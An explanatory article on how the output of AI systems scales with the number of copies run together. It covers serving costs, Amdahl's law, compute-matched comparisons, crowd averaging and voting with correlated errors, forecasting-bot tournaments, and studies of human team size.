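# How the capability of AI systems scales with the number of copies working together

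## What it means to add copies, and how the gain is measured

An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. To run the model, the developer loads the file onto chips and feeds it text. The developer can run as many copies at once as the chips allow, so one copy or ten thousand can work on the same problem. What a developer can get done depends on both the number of copies and how good each one is, and how far more copies can make up for weaker ones varies greatly from task to task. A hundred copies do nearly a hundred times as much as one on some tasks, but only about as well as one on others, despite costing a hundred times as much to run.

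An agent (or copy, or instance) is one running session of a model, with its own working text and tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. A swarm is a large group of agents working on one goal at the same time.

### How copies run and what they share

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier text in the session, called the agent's context. The chip stores intermediate results for the context so that it does not have to reprocess all the text at each step. A running copy therefore needs memory for the weights and for its context, but only the context memory grows with the number of copies.

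*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a small model of 13 billion parameters on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up about 65% of the memory, however many requests the chip was serving, and close to 30% went to the contexts. Each token of context needed 800 kilobytes, so a full context of 2,048 tokens needed 1.6 gigabytes, and about seven fitted beside the weights. Models and chips have both grown since, but the mechanism is the same. The chip also spends much of its time moving weights from memory to processor, and one move can serve every copy in the batch. Until the memory runs out, adding a copy therefore takes much less memory and data movement than running the first.

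However, running more copies on a fixed stock of chips makes each copy slower. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled the trade-off between the cost per token and the rate at which a single copy produces tokens. A developer therefore has to choose between many slower copies and fewer faster ones, and the faster copies may well be better for a task whose steps must be done in sequence.

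Copies run on the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and skills and, to a large extent, the same blind spots. They do not share context, so what one agent finds out stays in its own session unless it writes the finding down somewhere another agent will read it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running several copies of the company's coding tool together, describes how a lead agent starts the others and gives each a written prompt. The new agents load the project's files and standing instructions, but not the lead's conversation history. The agents then exchange messages through mailbox files and claim tasks from a shared list, which locks so that two agents cannot take the same one.

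Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a lighter arrangement, in which a helper does a side task in its own context and returns only a summary. This keeps search results and logs out of the main agent's context, but a helper that reads forty files and reports in one paragraph passes on very little of what it read. An orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task, hands out the parts and combines the results, often has only such summaries to work from.

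### Three different gains

The claim that ten copies are better than one can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another. If thirty copies each translate one chapter of a book, they finish it sooner than one copy would. If each translates a different book, no single book is finished sooner, but more books get translated in the same time. One copy could have done all of this work alone, given enough time. A third kind of gain is in what the system can do at all, as when a group finds a proof that one copy would not find however long it ran. This gain matters most for questions about superintelligence.

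In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a task is beyond one agent entirely or only beyond it within certain limits. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent (Claude Opus 4) directed helpers running a smaller model (Claude Sonnet 4). As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company found that this group outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The group split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched company by company and failed. One agent can look up a company's board, but this one couldn't do it dozens of times within whatever limits of time and context applied. A claim that a group solves what one agent cannot is therefore incomplete unless it includes the limits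 on the one agent.

### Amdahl's law

For the gain in speed there is an old and simple formula, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about parallel processors supplies. Let S be the fraction of a task that must run serially, one step after another, and let N be the number of processors, or here agents, that split the remainder evenly. Then

speedup = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/N)

Suppose a task would take one agent 100 hours, 5 of them serial, so that S = 5%. Ten agents would need 14.5 hours, which is the 5 serial hours plus a tenth of the other 95. A hundred agents would need 5.95 hours, and no number of agents could finish in less than 5.

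| Agents (N) | Hours needed | Speedup | Speedup per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 | approaches 0 |

Going from one copy to ten saves 85.5 hours, and going from ten to 100 saves another 8.55. A related measure of the serial part is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, however many copies there are. Adding copies doesn't shorten the time this chain takes, but using faster copies does.

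Amdahl's formula also overestimates the speedup, because it leaves out the overhead of coordination. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on teams of one to five agents, built from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, with twenty programming subtasks per team. In the most parallel version, eighteen of the subtasks were independent, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup over all runs was 1.36 times. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, it was 0.88 times, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, or started on a function before the code it relied on existed. On the serial tasks, preassigned teams used on average 5.83 times the tokens for a speedup of 1.13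 times.

These jobs were small, so a few messages back and forth made up a large share of the work, and the models are no longer the newest. The result is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in a project that lasts for days. Still, Anthropic similarly advises its users to start with three to five agents for most work, and with three even if there are fifteen independent tasks.

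Amdahl's formula holds the task fixed, so it doesn't limit how many tasks get done. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger tasks. If a hundred agents spend an hour on a project, with 3 minutes of serial work and 57 of fully parallel work, they do what would take one agent about 95 hours. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both ideas to office work, with human judgment as the serial part. On this account, extra agents help little with a problem that is new at every step, but they let a person get through many more routine problems in the same time. Forecasters of AI progress mostly use a different formula, N^λ, for the research effort of N parallel researchers. This effort grows without limit, but when λ is below 1, each added researcher contributes less than the one before.

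Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws similar distinctions for minds far beyond the human level. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any present mind or organisation across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses companies, which come closest to the collective form, to illustrate the differences. No number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have arrived at general relativity. Adding copies leads most directly to the collective form, though whether that form would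 come first is in dispute.

### Four ways to combine copies

A swarm's gain depends on how its agents' work is combined. The simplest method is to give every agent the whole question and average their answers or take a vote. This removes errors that differ from agent to agent, but not errors that most of them make. A correct answer that only one agent in a hundred finds will also lose the vote.

By contrast, selecting the best attempt can work with only one success in a hundred, provided that a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model acting as judge, can recognise it. The method's performance is therefore limited by how reliably the verifier identifies successful attempts.

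In a discussion, agents read each other's answers and revise their own. Whether this can help depends partly on what evidence each agent starts with. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if all the agents share a prompt containing all the relevant evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the right answer. Discussion may still improve their answers by giving them more time to reason, but they could also have had that time separately. If each agent holds a different part of the evidence, the proof does not apply, and discussion may be the only way to combine the parts.

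The remaining method is to divide the work so that each agent does only a piece of it. This is the method that Amdahl's law describes. It is also the one that can handle a job too large for any single context, and the one where a bad split or a lost message does the most damage. Andrew Ng, in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, compares the difficulty of dividing the work to what a manager faces when splitting a complex piece of software among a team of engineers.

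Real systems mix these methods. One design in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) is part voting and part division of labour. It sends the full question to two solvers, a fact extractor, and a sceptic, and another agent then combines their outputs.

### Matched compute

A group of agents nearly always uses more tokens than a single agent, and a single agent also improves when it is allowed to use more. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison, an agent uses about 4 times the tokens of an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times. Anthropic's multi-agent research system therefore had a 90.2% advantage over a single agent while using roughly four times as many tokens. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a software company's summary of the same work, reports that token usage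 explained 80% of the variance in performance. Some of the gain may come from having a group, but the comparison cannot show how much.

The remedy is to match compute by allowing one agent and the group the same total number of tokens. This often changes the conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single pass by one model and which also reported how that model did when it answered several times, typically with a vote over the answers. In 53 of the 123, the group did not beat this stronger baseline. In one of the audited studies, across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A simple vote over the five agents' opening answers, taken before any of them had read the others, scored 74.7%, so the discussion used extra tokens and lowered the score.

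Those extra tokens mount up quickly, because agents have to read as well as write. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in every round after the first each one reads the latest message of every other. If a message makes up a fraction r of the tokens in one independent attempt (prompt and answer together), the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that comes to 20. A fair rival to this debate is thus a vote over twenty answers, and a vote over five is a generous concession to the debaters. The concession does no harm when the cheaper method wins anyway, as it did above. To show that discussion helps, however, the rival must have spent at least as much.

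Tran and Kiela ran a stricter test, on questions that require chaining several facts together. They capped thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, at the same total for a single agent and for each of five multi-agent designs. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while debate, the best multi-agent design, averaged 38.8%. They also argue from theory that messages between agents derive from the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. An agent that uses its whole context perfectly therefore gains nothing from the messages.

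This argument is weakest where it assumes that a single agent uses its context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents working step by step overtook the single agent. Their token budgets were also small. At 10,000 thinking tokens the single agent had barely improved, to 42.6%, while the design in which a judge picks among independent answers had climbed from 33.3% to 42.0%. A single agent soon runs out of useful ways to use more tokens. Anthropic defends its own design on much the same grounds in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, which says that several agents are a way to use more tokens on tasks that exceed the limits of one. If that is right, it is a poor objection to a large swarm that its gains came only from using more tokens, since a single agent could not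 have put the same tokens to use.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison could hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools and verifiers. No experiment can match all of them at once, and whether one agent or a group does better can depend on which are matched. A user who needs an answer within ten minutes and does not much mind the cost should compare the two at equal time. The group may then win on a task where it loses at equal tokens.

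## Crowds that average or vote: from guesses at a fair to language models

People have studied averaging and voting in human crowds for more than a century, and the same mathematics applies to language models. It also gives a measure of how much shared mistakes limit the gain from a bigger crowd.

### Averaging guesses

The best-known case is a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the entry cards and analysed the 787 usable ones in *Vox Populi* (1907). The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, so the median was 9 pounds too high, or 0.8%. The middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, and according to Galton's table, only about one guess in ten was closer than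 the median.

The mean was even closer, at 1,197 pounds according to the blog post *vox populi* (2011). Galton preferred the median, and *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* points out that he gave the mean only in answer to a question.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Each guess is the true weight, plus an error that the whole crowd shares, plus an error of the guesser's own. If the individual errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, the average of N of them has a standard deviation of σ/√N. If σ is 50 pounds, the average has a standard deviation of 5 pounds with a hundred guessers and half a pound with ten thousand. Averaging does not reduce the shared error. If everyone underestimates how much fat the animal carries, the average converges on the wrong weight as the crowd grows.

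Galton's crowd probably had some shared error too. Given how widely the guesses varied, chance would typically move the median of 787 independent guesses by only about 2 pounds, so most of the 9-pound error would have remained even if many more people had entered. The crowd was also well informed. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that the great majority of competitors at such events were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle.

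Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tried the same thing with language models. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation problems, thirty times each. Gemini's estimates of the number of units of blood donated in a day were off by 17% on average, but the mean of the thirty was off by only 1%. Claude's estimates of an online retailer's share price were off by 22.55% on average, and their mean was off by the same amount, because every estimate was too low and no errors cancelled out.

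Brenne and Meske report that averaging reduced the error in nearly every case. This was largely to be expected, since the error of an average can never be larger than the average error of the individual guesses. Their more useful result is that the reduction varied widely, from nothing to nearly all of the error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the corresponding theory for votes. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

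The majority's chance of being right is the sum, over every k greater than N/2, of the probability that exactly k of the N voters are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
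| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the threshold can be well below one half. The most common answer wins, so if a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, a large enough vote will pick the right one. If 35% of its attempts make the same mistake, a large vote will pick that mistake instead. Voting therefore helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one and does harm otherwise.

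### When voters make the same mistakes

Condorcet's result depends heavily on independence. To see how much, count each agent's answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each of these scores has a variance of v = p(1 − p). Now suppose that any two agents' scores have a correlation of ρ, from 0 if their errors are independent to 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the group's average score contains N terms of size v, one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the total by N² gives

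variance of the average = v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

With fully independent agents, the variance would simply be v divided by their number. The effective number of agents is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the actual group:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take this formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for samples of people who resemble one another. It is also Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the serial fraction S, so it has the same kind of ceiling. As N grows, the effective number of agents approaches 1/ρ, because each new agent increases the numerator and denominator by nearly the same proportion. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

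| Agents (N) | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

For voters who are each right 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 removes nearly all of the gain Condorcet found in majority voting. By Bertalanič and Fortuna's approximation, a majority of 101 such voters is right about 64% of the time, compared with 98% for independent voters, and adding more voters barely raises the 64%.

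Copies of a model make correlated errors even when they never communicate, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of yes-or-no questions, and is right 90% of the time on five eighths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A vote among thousands of copies will get nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, for a score of 62.5%. The vote identifies the model's usual answer very precisely, but this raises the score by only 2.5 percentage points. The correlation between the copies' errors across the test is 0.625, so the ceiling is 1.6 effective agents. Copies can also make the same choices, as when Anthropic's coding agents picked identical projects.

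### Crowds of AI forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of crowds because nobody can have memorised the answer to a question about the future. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions during a public tournament with 925 human participants on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the answers. They computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

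The crowd of models scored 0.20 and the crowd of people 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so the crowd did worse than its best member, although 31 questions are too few to be sure of the ranking. The models were also biased towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened, and taking the median cannot correct a bias that most of the models share.

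Adding human forecasts to the crowd helped more. In a second experiment, GPT-4 scored 0.17 by itself and 0.14 after seeing the median human forecast and revising its own. The simple average of GPT-4's first forecast and the human median scored 0.13.

A plain average or median gives every model the same weight. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested whether learned weights do better, using fifteen models without internet access and 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313 (lower is better), which is worse than always answering 50%. A logistic regression that learned each model's weight from 160 older questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the other models' errors (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy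 had almost no bearing on its weight.

The theory of correlated errors would predict this, but a score of 0.241 is barely better than 0.25. Much of the improvement may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%.

### People and bots on Metaculus in 2026

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date. Metaculus now runs regular tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots, and sets some of the same questions to ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. It pools each side's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. The bot team's score is negative if the Pros were more accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024:

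| Season | Bot team's score against the Pro team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The Pros still did better as individuals, with four of the ten finishing ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring.

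Pooling explains little of this progress. Metaculus chose and pooled the bot team in the same way in mid-2025 and spring 2026, so apart from luck in which questions were asked, the jump of almost 19 points between those seasons must have come mainly from better bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring season, for which Metaculus also tested the effect of team size directly. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, so pooling added roughly 2.5 points. This may be an underestimate, because the winning bot already combined several of its own runs into each forecast.

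Teams got worse as they grew beyond ten bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, almost 12 points below the team of the best ten. Perry-Coste's point about the butchers applies here, since a crowd gains from new members only if they know roughly as much as the existing ones.

The bots themselves improved because both their models and their scaffolds got better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes scaffolds as programs that lead a model through a long research process with prompts and tools. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use much the same prompt every season with new models. These came first and second in the first two quarters of 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Since they too had newer models by then, the other developers' lead probably came from their scaffolds. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*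 of 39 developers in autumn 2025 similarly concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses frontier models.

Whether AI now matches the best human forecasters in general is in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues from the institute's own test that it probably does. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells human forecasts. One of its objections is that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. This would be a clear case of shared error, since bots that all follow the same price will overreact together, however many there are.

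### Measuring the effective number of agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how quickly the effective number levels off for language models. They gave teams of up to thirty agents 724 difficult multiple-choice academic questions (MMLU-Hard), 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), and 1,017 arithmetic word problems, which they had to answer with a number (GSM-Hard). They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the experiments with two others of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.

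The basic formula treats ρ as fixed, but correlation might change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore let ρ equal cN^(−β), which gives a law with two parameters:

effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation is the same at every team size, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c, but each added agent contributes less than the one before. The effective number grows in proportion to the team only if β is at least 1. Bertalanič and Fortuna named the law after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people each produce less when they work in larger groups.

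When copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered separately and voted, β was 0 on both multiple-choice tests. The value of c was 0.93 on MMLU-Hard and 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, so the ceilings were about 1.1 and 1.2 effective agents. Thirty copies gave hardly more varied answers than one. These figures show that the correlation between independent samples can be close to 1 across a whole test. The paper's remark that this correlation is zero by construction is true only of repeated attempts at a single question.

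On the word problems, c was 0.43 and β was 0.25, which gives about 4.7 effective agents for a team of thirty. If the law held far beyond the sizes tested, ten thousand agents would count as about 23 effective agents.

Even that is probably an overestimate. The effective number here reflects how varied the answers are, so a team can score high by making thirty different mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna also computed the number from whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, for teams whose agents had revised their answers with or without seeing one another's. On this measure, β was close to 0 on the word problems too, and the ceiling was no higher than about 1.4.

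Agents can have a low effective number because they are all correct, so a low number is not always a bad sign. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87% on MMLU-Hard by itself. Five copies of it had an effective number of 1.02 after discussion, but there were few errors for a vote to correct.

The law is mainly useful for planning, because a developer could run a trial with five copies before paying for thirty. When fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, it predicted the effective number for teams of seven to thirty with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 12% for the other two small models. However, the agents had no tools, and all the experiments used the same fairly low setting for randomness in the models' output. More randomness would probably make the answers less alike.

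### Mixing different models

The obvious way to lower the correlation is to use models that fail on different questions. Suppose that a large team has equal numbers of agents from G different models, with a correlation of ρ_W between agents that share a model and ρ_B between agents that do not. By Bertalanič and Fortuna's extension of the formula, the correlation for the team as a whole approaches

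ρ_W/G + ρ_B(G − 1)/G

If ρ_W is 0.3, ρ_B is 0.1 and there are three models, this comes to 0.167. The ceiling rises from 3.3 effective agents to 6, and adding more copies of the same three models will not raise it further.

In practice the gain was smaller. Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed their three small models in equal numbers and let the agents discuss each question. According to the fitted law, this raised the ceiling from 1.18 to 1.86 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.74 to 2.85 on the word problems. The values measured with thirty agents rose less, from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.79 to 2.25 on the word problems. Models from different companies were far from independent. On the same scale as ρ, agreement averaged 0.76 between agents running different models and 0.82 between agents running the same one. The discussion probably accounts for part of this agreement, because it tends to make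 answers more alike.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, looked at accuracy directly. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Some teams had one model and others had several. In some, each agent also received its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. For teams that voted, the average results were:

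| Team | Best accuracy at any size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If each independent line of reasoning removes at least a share α of the remaining uncertainty about the answer, then at most a fraction (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty is left after K of them. If α is 0.3, that is at most 24% after four lines of reasoning and 6% after eight, so returns diminish even when every new agent adds an independent line of reasoning. Teams of identical agents level off sooner because additional agents stop adding new lines of reasoning.

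The paper's headline result is that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones, but errors cancelling out cannot explain it. When two voters disagree there is no majority, and if a coin toss decides, the pair is right exactly as often as its members are on average. The mixed pairs must therefore have succeeded because of which models and personas were in them, or because of how the experiment settled ties. The figure for identical agents is also an average over three single-model teams, so a mixed team could beat it without beating sixteen copies of the best of the three models.

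Yang and colleagues estimated K without knowing the right answers by converting each agent's written reasoning into a vector and measuring how many different directions the vectors covered. On ARC, a set of science questions, this measure rose from 1.20 for identical voters to 1.52 for fully mixed ones, while accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But personas alone raised the measure by 0.15 and accuracy by only 0.2 points, while different models alone raised the measure by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. The measure seems to pick up differences in wording as well as reasoning. A developer with ten thousand copies of one model can easily give each copy a different persona, but across the seven tests, that change alone raised the best accuracy of a vote by about half a percentage point.

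## Human teams: why output per person falls as groups grow

Unlike voters, who need no contact with each other, people who share a task have to coordinate. They may also try less hard when others are working beside them. Both effects lower output per person as a group grows, but they could be weaker among copies of an AI.

### Pulling on a rope

Maximilien Ringelmann, after whom Bertalanič and Fortuna named their law for teams of language models, was a French agricultural engineer. In the 1880s he measured how hard people could push or pull a load. Comparing groups with individuals was a secondary aim, as Kravitz and Martin explain in *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986). The figures that psychologists usually quote come from a short summary published in 1927. If a person pulling alone counts as 100%, each person pulled at 93% in a pair, 85% in a group of three, and 49% in a group of eight. Eight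 people therefore pulled about as hard as four would have separately.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner later called this shortfall process loss, the gap between what a group's members could produce together and what they do produce. With eight people on the rope, the potential is 8 units, the actual pull is 3.9 and the process loss is 4.1. Steiner attributed such losses to poor coordination, as when people pull at different moments, and to lower motivation. Ringelmann mainly blamed coordination.

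In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) separated the two causes. They first repeated the measurement with 17 groups of six male students. The average pull per person fell to 91% of the solo level in pairs, 82% in groups of three and 78% in groups of six. They then blindfolded 36 other students and told them that up to five partners were pulling behind them. The partners were actors who only pretended to pull, so the students had nobody to coordinate with, but their average pull still fell to 85% with two supposed partners and was 86% with five.

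The comparison is rough because the procedures differed slightly, but it suggests that lower effort caused about 14 of the 22 percentage points lost in groups of six. Ingham and colleagues offer one possible reason: nobody could tell how hard any one member of a group was pulling, so a student could ease off unnoticed. They also cite measurements of ants, which pulled their prey at about 77% of their individual force when three or four worked together. Ants presumably don't ease off because they think nobody will notice, so some of the loss in groups probably has nothing to do with motivation.

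In all these experiments, the total pull still rose as the group grew, even though the average pull per person fell.

### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that existing staff have to stop working to train the newcomers. Suppose five engineers have two weeks of work left, and their manager hires five more. If each newcomer takes up all of one engineer's time for the first week, nobody makes any progress that week. In the second week, ten people do the remaining ten person-weeks of work, and the project finishes when it would have without the new hires. If training takes any longer, the hires delay the project. If the original five had ten weeks of work left, the same hires would save four weeks.

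The other reason is communication. If everyone has to keep everyone else informed, N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each person has N − 1 colleagues and each pair involves two people. Ten times as many people form roughly a hundred times as many pairs. A hierarchy eliminates most of the pairs that have to communicate. Without one, fifty people form 1,225 pairs. Split into ten teams of five, they form 100 pairs within the teams. The ten team leaders form two groups of five, which adds 20 pairs, and the heads of those two groups form one more, for a total of 121.

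| People | Pairs if everyone informs everyone | Pairs in a hierarchy built from groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 121 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1,246 |

Suppose that keeping up with one colleague takes 1% of a person's working time. Without a hierarchy, where everyone keeps up with everyone else, N people do the work of N(1 − 0.01(N − 1)) people. Output peaks at a team of 50, which does the work of about 25 people. A team of 101 gets nothing done, because its members spend all their time keeping each other informed. In the hierarchy of 500, communication takes up the time of only about 25 people.

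But information gets lost as it moves through the hierarchy. In the 500-person case, news from a worker in one branch may pass through six other people before it reaches a worker in another. If each of them passes on 90% of what matters, only 53% arrives.

### A realistic task

Rope-pulling requires no knowledge and gives people no chance to correct each other's mistakes. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) tested teams on a job that volunteers do after disasters. They recruited workers online and put them in 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had an hour to go through 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon in the Philippines, find the reports of damage and put each event on a map. Nobody told the teams how to organise themselves. The score combined precision (the share of a team's reported events that were correct)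 with recall (the share of the 49 known events that it found).

Larger teams made better maps, although many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Under Brooks's law, the maps should have become worse beyond some team size. However, members of the largest teams put in about 30% less effort each than people working alone. They also spent less of their time classifying events, which takes thought, and more discarding irrelevant messages, which often takes one click. They did this even though their pay depended on both their own active time and their team's result.

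Mao and colleagues also compared the teams with the pooled reports of equal numbers of people who had worked alone, which is the human equivalent of matched compute. Pooled solo workers generally did better than small teams. With 16 or more people, however, teams averaged 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.348 for the pooled workers. The pooled workers found more of the events, but their map also contained everyone's mistakes, whereas team members could correct one another.

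The benefits of working together outweighed the loss of effort in the larger teams. The size of the advantage is less certain, because only eight teams had 16 or more members and the pooling method was crude. The pooled map might have been much better if the experimenters had kept only events that at least two solo workers reported.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Some teams work better than others of the same size. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups have a general ability, much as individuals have general intelligence. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review, explains that this collective intelligence factor, or c, is derived from correlations between teams' performance on a variety of mental tasks. If c depends mostly on how members work together, a developer might be able to make a swarm more capable by organising it better, without improving the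 model.

So far the evidence for this is weak. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on other group tasks, so c accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The few studies that also took members' individual intelligence into account gave a correlation of just 0.06 between individual IQ and group performance, but *High-performing teams* cautions that five samples are too few for a reliable estimate. It also cites Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who argued that a single factor exists only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, not for work that involves planning or creativity.

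### Large and small teams in science

Research has no answer key like the map's 49 events, so studies of scientific teams rely on citations. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used an index of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index is 1 if later papers always cite the paper without its references, and −1 if they always cite both.

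By this measure, disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist. *Nature* published the final version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, in 2019. It covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and became very influential.

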